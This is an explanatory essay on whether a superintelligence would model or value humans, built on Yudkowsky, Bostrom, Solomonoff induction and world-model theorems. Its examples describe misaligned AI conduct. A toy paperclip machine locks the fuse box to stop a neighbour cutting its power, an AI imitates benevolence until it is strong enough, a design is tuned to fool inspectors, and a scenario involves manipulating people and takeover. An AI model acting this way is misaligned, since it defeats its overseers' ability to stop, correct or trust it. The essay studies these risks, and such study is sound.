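# Would a superintelligence know or care that humans exist?

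## Five questions inside one

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. How such a system would treat humans is a central question in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence. People often answer either that it would be indifferent to humans or that anything so intelligent would be bound to notice and value them. Both answers treat several separate questions as one. A system might have plenty of evidence of humans without forming any model of them, or it might understand them very well and still have no stake in what happens to them.

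The best-known statement of indifference comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The chapter appeared in a volume on global catastrophic risks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, but the sentence was already in a draft that Yudkowsky (2006) dated 31 August 2006. In 2019 the British journalist Tom Chivers used the sentence's opening words as the title of a book about Yudkowsky's circle.

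People mostly quote the line alone, which makes it sound more sweeping than it does in the chapter. There it closes a scenario in which an AI learns to design proteins and works its way up to molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom). The AI can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky writes that this is fatal for us if the AI does not take into account how the rearrangement affects living things and people. So the claim has two conditions, enormous power and a goal in which people do not figure. He kept the second condition when he used the line again in March 2023, in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. There the line describes what we get "absent that caring". Developers could in principle make an AI care, though he thinks nobody yet knows how. The claim also does not include a date.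 In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) warned readers that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean he thought it would happen soon.

In that sentence, Yudkowsky denies only that the AI would care about humans. His scenarios require it to know about them. The AI of the 2008 chapter may pay a courier to hurry a parcel, and in the 2023 article it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. To do either, it would need a working knowledge of firms, payments and the people it deals with. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suggest that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop, because humans who saw through it would destroy it. To do that, it would need a fairly good idea of what humans hope to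 see.

### The questions, and a road over an ant colony

"Would a superintelligence know or care that humans exist?" contains at least these:

1. Does the system have evidence that humans exist?
2. Does its world model represent them? (A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what its own actions would cause.)
3. Does it represent them as agents, things whose behaviour it predicts by ascribing beliefs and goals to them?
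4. Does it know their interests?
5. Do those interests carry any weight in its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a crew building a road across an ant colony can have evidence of the colony without having any representation of it. The surveyor's aerial photographs show the anthills as pale specks along the route, but nobody has asked what the specks are, and the drawings for the road include no ants.

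Then an engineer enters the specks as loose soil, with a volume to dig out and replace. This improves the model, which now correctly predicts where the ground would have sunk, but it represents the colony only as a property of the ground. Traffic planners do much the same to people when they treat the cars on a motorway as a fluid with a density and a speed.

At lunch, a digger driver watches some ants head for a crumb. He moves the crumb and correctly guesses that they will turn and follow it. He is now predicting their behavior well by treating them as agents, but he has no idea what the colony needs to survive the summer.

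An entomologist on the environmental survey tells the road crew about warmth and drainage in an ant colony, and about what happens to the colony if it loses its queen. The crew members believe everything she says and have nothing against ants, but they still build the road on schedule.

The word "interests" here covers both what an agent wants and what would be good for it. The two can differ, as when ants want sugar that has been poisoned. Whoever lays the bait has to understand both what ants want and what kills them, so knowing someone's interests in detail is no sign of wishing them well.

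A person can know that something will happen to him and not care. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain due on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man need not be stupid, if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

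Concern can exist without knowledge, though, so the five questions are not a series of steps leading up to concern. A driver who would brake for any hedgehog may still run one over in the dark, and a rescue party searches a collapsed building for people who may not be there. Likewise, a goal that gives humans weight would not protect them from a superintelligence that failed to detect where they were.

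People may fuse these questions partly because of a mistake Yudkowsky describes in the 2008 chapter that Bostrom quotes. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a property of the woman, without considering the monster's mind. "Humans are too insignificant to notice" and "humans are too remarkable to ignore" make the same mistake. Both sound like facts about humans, but all five questions are about the system: what reaches it, what it predicts, and what it is trying to bring about.

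### A machine that counts paperclips

The stock example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. A very modest one will do to fix the remaining terms. Picture a machine in a workshop that has to choose a plan for the night. Its world model gives the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o if it carries out plan a. Its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, gives each outcome a number U(o), and here the number is simply the count of paperclips. The machine works out the expected score of each plan,

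EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

summing over the possible outcomes, and takes the plan with the highest.

The machine can run quietly and make 700 clips in a night, or run loudly and make 1,000. A man next door is trying to sleep, and on half of the loud nights he gets up straight away and cuts the power at the fuse box, so the machine makes nothing. The machine can prevent this by spending a few minutes locking the fuse box before it runs loudly, which leaves time for 990 clips. The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on these exact values.

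| Plan | Expected clips, no people in the model | Expected clips, the sleeper in the model | Expected score, the sleeper in the model and 400 points off for waking him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run quietly | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Run loudly | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Lock the fuse box, run loudly | 990 | 990 | 590 |

The machine runs loudly when its model doesn't include people. It predicts that it will make 1,000 clips a night but averages 500, and its model has no variable for the cause of the shortfall.

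Suppose the machine's model now includes the sleeping neighbour, but its utility function stays the same. The expected yield of a loud night drops to 500 because he may cut the power. If the fuse box had no lock, the machine would run quietly, and the neighbour might well think it considerate. Since there is a lock, it shuts him out and keeps him awake until morning. Keeping the power on is an instrumental goal, which the machine pursues only because it helps with another goal, and the man matters to it only as a cause of power cuts. Bostrom describes the same reversal on a larger scale. An AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people while cooperation yields the most digits, and turn on them as soon as it expects more digits from destroying them. He notes that human beings may be threats to such a system and "certainly constitute physical resources", which gives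 it reasons to keep track of them but not to spare them.

Information about the sleeper still has value to the machine. The usual measure, which Bostrom gives in a note, is the difference between what the best decision yields with the information and without it. Here that is 990 minus 500, or 490 clips a night. If the man could not reach the fuse box, the figure would be zero, because information that never changes a decision has no value to a system that does not value knowledge for its own sake.

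The utility function changes only in the last column. Waking the man now subtracts 400 points, so the machine runs quietly whether or not the door is locked. For the fifth question, concern means positive weight, in a system's final goals, on what happens to humans or on what they want. Indifference means zero weight, whatever the system knows. A small positive weight may not change the choice. With a penalty of 100 points, the locked-door plan would still win by 890 to 700, and the penalty must exceed 290 points before the quiet plan wins. The 400-point penalty would have no effect on the machine with no people in its model, because no plan would ever appear to wake anybody.

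Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the practical side of the distinction between predicting and scoring with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. They argue that nobody could tell by inspecting the program that it would win, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. They also expect an agent to revise its model of the world whenever a tactic fails, but to keep the same utility function in most cases, because an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself will usually have reason to keep its goals.

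Real systems may not divide neatly into two parts. A utility function describes what a system pursues, but the system may not contain a list of scores. Bostrom also allows for a highly capable system so alien in its construction that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. The later questions on the list would need rewording before anyone could answer them for such a system.

### Who gives the short answers

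Yudkowsky and many who learned the subject from him think a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans by default. The reference entry on "unfriendly" AI at LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, says there are strong reasons to expect almost any powerful general AI to be lethal unless someone has explicitly programmed it to be benevolent. In *Book Review*, his piece on Chivers's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates the idea with the woolly mammoth and the moa, which humans wiped out more or less as a by-product of pursuing other things, though the hunters presumably knew a great deal about moas. Bostrom is often put in the same camp, but he claims less. His orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is about which minds are possible. He adds that a mind with a trivial goal is probably easier to build than one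 that values human welfare, but he leaves open that deliberate effort could produce the second.

People who hold the opposite answer are harder to identify. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the benevolence we associate with wise people, but he names nobody who assumes it. The idea goes back to Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates maintains that no one who knows the better course willingly takes the worse. A related modern view, moral internalism, holds that whoever sincerely recognises a moral obligation is to some degree motivated to act on it. If a superintelligence would also discover the moral truth, and that truth favours us, benevolence seems to follow from intelligence. In a looser version of the idea, a reader commenting on Aaronson's review wonders whether a superintelligence made of many sub-agents might develop something like ethics because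 its parts would have to learn to cooperate.

A person can doubt Yudkowsky's forecasts without belonging to this second group. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he rejected. The list of steps began with the claim that AIs are not automatically nice, and went on to the paperclip maximiser, which would forgo the clips it could make from you if it left you alive. Caplan (2016) found much of the first item too full of jargon to judge, but he immediately agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

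## What evidence would reveal that humans exist

The paperclip machine with no people in its model expected 1,000 clips from every loud night and averaged 500. The shortfall was evidence of the man next door, but poor evidence, since a worn fuse that blew on half the loud nights would have left the same figures. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, makes this exact. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some data D, it comes to

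odds after the data = odds before × P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂).

The likelihood, P(D | H₁), is the probability of getting exactly the data D if H₁ is true. Suppose the machine considers three explanations: a reliable power supply that fails one night in a hundred, a worn fuse that fails on half of the loud nights, and a neighbour who cuts the power on half of them. Over ten loud nights, the power fails five times. The probability of that sequence is 0.5¹⁰ with the worn fuse and 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ with the reliable supply, so the data favour the fuse over the reliable supply by a factor of about ten million. But the fuse and neighbour hypotheses give every sequence of nights the same probability, so neither a thousand more nights nor a faster processor would help the machine tell them apart.

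A weekly pattern might reveal that humans exist. Suppose the neighbour spends every Sunday at his sister's, and the machine notices seven Sundays in a row without a power cut. With a worn fuse, that would happen one time in 128. The odds for a man who is away on Sundays must be divided by seven, because the day could have been any day of the week, but they still favour him over the fuse by about 18 to 1.

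### Every program at once

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would do with a given body of data. In Solomonoff induction the data are a string of bits and the hypotheses are all the programs that a fixed computer could run. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it, and a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. As the data arrive, the reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The total weight still standing after a string x is

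M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Nobody could build this, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will ever print another bit. People use it as an upper limit on what any reasoner could learn.

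Even an ideal reasoner can lack the evidence to distinguish the worn fuse from the neighbour. Suppose two programs, of 1,000 and 1,010 bits, produce the same first million bits of output. The shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer, and still has 1,024 times the weight after a million bits of data. Computing power helps a reasoner find out what each hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't change those predictions. The ideal reasoner will therefore favour the shorter program, even if it is false, until some observation distinguishes the two.

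### Three frames of an apple

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story with commentary, Yudkowsky tried to show how much a superintelligence could infer from limited evidence. On an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests, stars begin to change brightness, one every second or so, each by a factor of exactly 256. After a month and a half, the changes have conveyed about four million bits, and almost everyone with a good brain is working on them. The bits form a grid of 512 columns by 256 rows, and the best theory is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later, and by the fifth, physicists can predict nearly everything in it.

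In this story, humanity represents the AI, and the senders, who are rather unintelligent aliens running our universe as a simulation, represent humans. Humans study the senders' psychology, persuade them to give access to their internet, and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by mail, whose contents turn into nanomachines. This takes half a billion years of our time, but only three days of theirs.

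In the commentary, Yudkowsky says that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. A bent blade of grass might suggest general relativity from the first frame. He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He accepts that there are limits, since a new bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that has no correlation with some quantity carries no information about it. But he complains that people who hear of a limit assume it lies near what they could manage themselves.

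The limit about correlation is the one that matters for finding humans. In the story, the scientists learn physics from the early grids but almost nothing about who sent them. They start on alien psychology only millennia later, when the pictures show creatures with tentacles moving objects around and making signs. At the very beginning, some careful people won't call the stars a message. They accept that something like intelligence is probably behind them, but point out that this doesn't narrow things down much. One reader objected that the scientists had a whole world of experience to draw on before the first star flickered, which a mind that had seen only the grids would lack.

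In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal takes the apple literally. He or she grants that the AI can work out the image format. One frame rules out every world incompatible with it. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, patches near its middle have moved further than patches near its edge. Some markings have disappeared round one side and others have appeared on the other, and nothing outside the red region has changed in this way. This is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple's speed is changing. Later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds very little to the first 20.

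Newton's theory holds that masses attract each other, and a film of two falling apples seems to count against it, because they drop side by side without drawing together. titotal puts the pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple ten billion times as hard. In ten seconds, on titotal's reckoning, the pull would move the apples by about the width of a hydrogen atom. (That should be nearer ten widths, because titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small for the force, but no webcam would pick that up either.)

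The film shows a steady downward acceleration, which fits many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. To explain the acceleration by masses attracting each other, the AI has to assume that there is an object out of shot some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The film gives even less reason to infer general relativity, since the observations that favoured it over Newton's theory were of Mercury's orbit and of light passing close to the sun. titotal then reveals that the apple and grass pictured at the top of the essay are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory.

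One reader replied that the two theories of gravity predict the same thing on data like these, so the frames cannot favour either, and their ranking depends on which is simpler to state from scratch. Einstein's equation is quite short for anyone familiar with curved geometry. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is much easier to simulate. But as the reader said, ease of simulation doesn't matter here, because Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not its running time. titotal eventually conceded that relativity might be simpler for somebody who knew everything Einstein knew, which an AI with three frames would not. The reader declined to defend the three-frame claim.

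Other readers argued about AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. A program that predicts a webcam's output needs more than the laws of physics. It also needs "bridge rules" that connect those laws to the pixels, such as that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. One reader expected these rules to take up far more bits than the laws, so that AIXI might choose strange laws that need simpler bridge rules. Another guessed that a megabyte of bridge rules would be enough and that AIXI might find them from a gigabyte of video. If humans appear in such a program, it will be in the bridge rules, as the people who made the camera and pointed it at an apple.

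Another reply argued that somebody decided to show the AI this picture, so any theory the AI considers has to allow for something intelligent that would do that. The same is true of the computer-generated apple, since somebody had to model it.

Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory as a hypothesis before it receives any data, so Yudkowsky's claim about relativity is true but nearly trivial if he meant only that relativity would be under consideration. If he meant that it would be among the leading candidates after three frames, titotal's argument is stronger.

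### A board game, a rock and some books

In 2008, readers of Yudkowsky's story debated what an AI could learn about humans from a video of a falling rock. One reader, Nick, doubted that it could deduce our psychology, because the video seemed equally likely to come from any number of alien species. Another, Marcello, listed what the video might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the structure of the camera (from lens flares, for example) and the colours its makers see, which would also show that they use sight rather than sonar. Nick replied that these clues would narrow the possibilities but still fit a wide range of psychologies, even among oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision.

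An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence each kind of data can provide. It involves three systems, all ideal reasoners. One learns a board game by playing against itself, one watches a video of a falling rock, and one reads text that humans wrote. Each system compares the hypothesis that humans exist and built it with the hypothesis that there are no humans and some other kind of maker built it. Each starts with odds of 1,048,576 to 1 against humans, as if they were one candidate among about a million. That number is 2²⁰, and each bit of evidence for humans doubles the odds in their favor, so a system needs 20 bits to reach even odds.

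| Evidence | Probability if humans built it | Probability if others did | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game: the choice of this game | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 524,288 to 1 against humans |
| Board game: a million games of self-play | p | p | 1 | 524,288 to 1 against |
| Rock: three colour channels | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 131,072 to 1 against |
| Rock: a frame rate that suits human eyes | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 | 32,768 to 1 against |
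| Rock: daylight and air like ours | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 8,192 to 1 against |
| Text: thirty sentences | 2³⁰ × q | q | 2³⁰ | 1,024 to 1 in favour |

In self-play, the moves depend on the rules and the system's own choices. Once the rules are fixed, a million games have the same probability whoever wrote the rules, so the system could become unbeatable without learning anything more about its makers. Only the choice of game provides information about them, and here it provides one bit.

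The three clues in the rock video provide seven bits of evidence if we treat them as independent, and all three come from the camera and the setting. The way the rock falls adds nothing, because it would fall the same way for any video maker on such a planet. Another hour of falling rocks would add little if the same camera filmed them in the same place.

The table assumes that each sentence of text is only twice as probable if humans exist as if they don't. That is a cautious figure for a sentence about toothache or a landlord, and a book has thousands of sentences. But further sentences do not keep doubling the odds against every rival hypothesis. Suppose a designer simulated a human civilisation in enough detail to produce the same books. This hypothesis predicts the text as well as the existence of real humans does, so only the extra length of its description counts against it. But the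 simulation would also contain people, so a reader of the books can hardly avoid evidence of humans either way. Experiments are needed to find out how much actual language models infer from such evidence.

Text is less decisive about who built the system reading it. Aliens might have collected our books and trained a system on them. Most sentences are equally probable whether humans or aliens built the system, so only the few that bear on the question, such as descriptions of how people build AI, can serve as evidence.

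A system could also become almost certain that something built it and still have no idea what. The probabilities multiply:

P(humans built me) = P(something built me) × P(humans built me | something built me).

The board-game system's world is a small square board with a handful of exact rules, and the pieces return to their places after every game. That looks very much like somebody's work, so we can set the first probability at 0.99. With the odds from the table, the probability that humans built it is still only about two in a million. *Dreams of AIXI*, an essay on simulated worlds, warns that people tend to imagine simulators as future versions of themselves, although the range of possible minds is vast. The AI's makers are likely to make the same mistake when they guess what it has concluded about them.

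### Keeping a system in the dark

Some people would like to keep advanced AI ignorant of humans. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and MIRI, urged safety researchers to work more on systems that don't model people. Their main example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, where people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI has a good model of what people approve of, its design may be better at passing inspection than at moving passengers, and the inspectors will have trouble seeing the difference. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about inspectors, a design that looks good is more likely to be good.

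They also worry about bugs, because swapping a plus and a minus in a goal about human preferences would probably have worse results than the same mistake in a goal about solving puzzles. A system with an accurate model of people also already has most of what it needs to manipulate them.

In the table's terms, the remedy is to choose data whose ratio stays close to 1. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by rules is much less likely to form models of humans than one that learns from human text and video. Developers of language models have chosen human data instead. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim to have settled the matter, and they admit that an AI that knows nothing about people is hard to make useful. For example, it is difficult to describe the task of designing a transit system without describing the humans it has to carry. Even an abstract puzzle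 carries some information about whoever set it, like the one bit from the choice of board game.

*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), by the LessWrong writer Jacob Cannell, suggests raising AIs that rationally believe they are humans. His *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) describes their worlds, which would probably start as low-technology historical or fantasy settings. Magic would stand in for technology, with spells as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so that testers could see what the agents did with power. The local religions would have to leave out any god who rewards kindness, because belief in one would distort the agents' behaviour. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, the same proposal under its unabbreviated title, says that information would generally only flow out of the simulation and that the agents would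 not know anyone was judging them.

These agents would know a good deal about minds like ours, since they would live among them. Cannell wants to hide the people watching them. His plan would therefore do little for Kumar and Garrabrant, who don't want the system to have that knowledge of minds in the first place. The plan would also give the agents plenty of clues about the people watching, because human writers would design the worlds, language models would fill in the villages and villagers, and human avatars might step in to guide the agents' early training.

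Code and hardware can also reveal a system's makers. A system that can read its own source code may find variable names in English, and settings such as 0.001 that suggest its makers count in tens. The layout of its memory and the precision of its arithmetic reflect decades of engineering choices that other makers might not have made. If it has a clock, it may notice that training tends to stop at weekends. These clues are evidence only for a system that can access them, so the least capable systems are the easiest to keep ignorant of humans. A board-game program whose only input is the position on the board gets none of these clues, while a system that inspects and rewrites its own code, as many people expect a superintelligence to do, could find most of them.

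Evidence from the makers' own corrections is harder to exclude. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that when inspectors reject a design, the programmers will probably change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the inspectors miss, even if no version has ever had data about people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the effect to be weaker than in a system that models its inspectors directly.

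## When a goal makes it necessary to model people

A system may receive plenty of evidence of humans and never use it. Training adjusts a learner to improve its score on some measure, such as how often it predicts the next word correctly or how much reward it collects. This process doesn't favour learning a distinction that never affects the score, and a learner with limited capacity scores better by using that capacity elsewhere. A language model's score depends directly on human behaviour because its task is to predict what people wrote, whereas the paperclip machine's score depends on people only when someone might cut its power.

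Whether a system has to model people depends on how much they affect its results. Two theorems by Google DeepMind researchers make part of this precise by showing that a system can't achieve some kinds of success without a model of whatever influences the outcome.

### Coping with changed circumstances

Suppose a system sees some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision and gets a score. The surroundings consist of variables that influence one another. A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can predict what would happen if someone intervened to change one.

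Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what such a system must know to keep deciding well after changes of this kind. They consider "local" interventions, which change one variable regardless of the values of the others, such as moving an object ten centimetres to the left, and random mixtures of these interventions. The system knows which change has happened but gets no practice under the new conditions. They assume that the best decision depends on the system's surroundings, and that the decision does not alter the other variables that determine the score. Their theorem therefore covers forecasting and classification, but not driving a car.

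The system's regret, δ, is the gap between the best possible expected score and its own. If δ is zero after every such change, the system's decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the score, including indirect influences and variables the system never observes. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, which may omit some weak causal links. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes how widely the outcome varies but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out nearly optimal decisions after any of these changes.

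An example with invented numbers shows how a system's decisions can reveal its model. The system forecasts whether a parcel will be ready by five o'clock and scores a point when it is right. Nobody acts on the forecast. When the packer is at work, the parcel is ready on time with probability 0.8. An experimenter makes sure the packer is at work, but also spoils the parcel with probability q, and tells the system both facts. The parcel is then ready with probability 0.8 × (1 − q), so a perfect forecaster switches from "ready" to "not ready" when q passes 0.375. An observer who knew nothing about the packer could calculate the 0.8 from that switching point, as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375). A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch slightly early or late, so the observer's figure could be off by up to about 0.04. With a regret of 0.1, it could be off by about 0.09.

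The packer's reliability is in the model because it affects the forecaster's score. If the forecaster also has to cope with bus strikes that keep the packer at home, the model must include the buses. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

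Even so, the model need not represent people as people. The theorem requires its variables to include every common cause, meaning anything that influences two or more of the other variables. A cause that influences only one variable can be left out and treated as chance. Suppose the paperclip machine's neighbour only ever cuts the power, on a random half of loud nights. The probability of a power cut can then account for him. If he also phones the landlord, who can throw the machine out, he becomes a common cause of power cuts and possible eviction, and the model needs a variable for him.

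Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the machine anyway, because the theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, and the machine's decision to run loudly wakes him. The assumption also excludes almost anything a superintelligence might do on Earth. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, establishes the result "even under mediation", meaning that decisions may affect the environment.

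### Goals that take many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for systems that do change their surroundings. At each step, the system sees the complete state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability P that depends only on the current state and the action. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities stay the same over time, and that the environment can get from any state to any other.

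A goal may be a single event, a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The best choice depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find the engineer. The formal version of the goal represents the engineer only as a state for the robot to reach.

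Suppose that for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the system's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than this formula suggests. The theorem holds however the system was built or trained. The proof works by giving the system goals of the form "achieve this or that" and inferring from its choice which it is better able to achieve. For example, someone could ask the robot to call the engineer a hundred times and to commit in advance to one of two results, either that the engineer comes at most 30 times or that he or she comes more often. By varying that threshold and finding where the robot changes its choice, an observer could estimate how often the engineer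 comes when called.

Suppose the engineer comes one time in ten, the robot can handle sequences of 201 sub-goals, and δ is 0.1. Then the error in its estimate is at most about 0.03. A robot with δ = 0.9, which succeeds at only a tenth of the best possible rate, would have to model the engineer just as accurately if it could handle sequences about nine times as long.

The bound is less informative for rare events. If somebody switches the robot off in one step out of a thousand, the bound with the same n and δ is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability, so the robot could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. The bound drops below 0.001 only when n passes about 2,200, and in that many steps somebody would switch the robot off about twice on average.

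When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues show that the proof can't be extended to this case. A system whose goals are all settled by its next action only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would turn left whether the probabilities of left and right working were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. They construct a system that makes the best possible choices for immediate goals whatever the transition probability is, so nobody could recover that probability from its behaviour. An automatic door can serve shoppers well this way, since it only has to be open in the next second if something is in front of the sensor.

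They also tested the idea on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. The trained systems failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but their choices still revealed accurate models as long as the systems did well on average. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem shows that a system's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. It does not show that the system plans with that model, and it applies only to systems that can see everything relevant to what happens next. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses systems that can't, which would include any system dealing with people, because it can't see their plans.

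Richens and colleagues point out that a system needs more causal knowledge to cope with changed circumstances than to pursue new goals in unchanged ones. Suppose a factory's machines stop at the same moment as its workers leave for lunch. While these conditions hold, a system pursuing its goals needs to know that the two events happen together. If the manager moves lunch, the system also needs to know whether the workers stop the machines or leave because the machines have stopped.

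### A woman with a mug

Neither theorem gives a system any reason to model people in more detail than its results require. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should take advantage of this. Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. A system of this kind often estimates the value v(s) of a state s, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. For a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, it updates the estimate to the average of

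r + γ × v(next state),

where r is the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they always give the same result for this update. Their predictions can otherwise differ as much as they like.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a crate down a narrow aisle or go the long way round. A woman who works nearby sometimes steps into the aisle. The rest of the trip is worth 10 points if the aisle is clear, 6 if she blocks it, and 8 if the robot goes the long way. To keep the sums short, this example leaves out immediate rewards and discounting. On one trip in five she is carrying a mug, which means she is going to the kettle at the far end of the aisle.

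| What the robot notices | Chance that she blocks the aisle | Value of the aisle | Value of the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving obstacle | 0.3 | 8.8 | 8 |
| A moving obstacle without a mug | 0.15 | 9.4 | 8 |
| A moving obstacle with a mug | 0.9 | 6.4 | 8 |

A robot that ignores the mug always takes the aisle and averages 8.8 points. A robot that notices the mug takes the long way when it sees one and averages 9.12. Distinguishing the two kinds of obstacle therefore gains 0.32 points a trip. Modeling the woman's thirst, her friends by the kettle and her opinion of the robot as well would add nothing, because it would give the same values as a model of obstacles with and without mugs. The robot could work beside her for years while representing her only as one of these obstacles.

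Then the manager gives the robot another job, clearing up fallen crates. The robot can't lift them, but it can beep, and seven times out of ten the woman comes and picks up the crate. A model in which she is an obstacle gives the wrong value for beeping, so it is no longer equivalent to the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions to the set can exclude models but never let in new ones. If the set includes all possible policies and functions, only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates.

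Their experiments used small standard tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models built for value equivalence generally led to better decisions than models built to predict every change of state, especially when the models had little capacity. The researchers suggest that the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and video games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, repeats the criticism that conventional methods may model irrelevant parts of the environment because they ignore what the model is for.

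Value equivalence is consistent with the two theorems, because they apply to systems that must do much more than move crates. Richens and colleagues require success at many goals, much as if the manager kept adding jobs. Having a single final goal doesn't exempt a system either. Richens and Everitt use one utility function throughout, but the system has to cope with many different changes. A paperclip maximiser that had to keep up production through strikes, elections and fuel shortages would need a model of what causes them.

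Grimm and colleagues leave things out of a model because its capacity is limited. A superintelligence might have capacity to spare and model the woman's thirst anyway. But their argument shows that its skill at moving crates would not be evidence that it models her thirst.

### Obstacles, helpers and rivals

The robot only has to deal with its warehouse, but a system with an ambitious goal on Earth would have to deal with much more. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, it would need metal, electricity and factories, and people own, guard or operate nearly all of these. People could switch the system off or change its goal, but they could also sell it steel and repair its machines. They might also build another superintelligence with a different goal, which would compete with it for the same planet. On this argument, the system can't ignore people even if its goal doesn't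 mention them.

The argument depends on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that some instrumental goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Later writers often group these goals under the heading of power.

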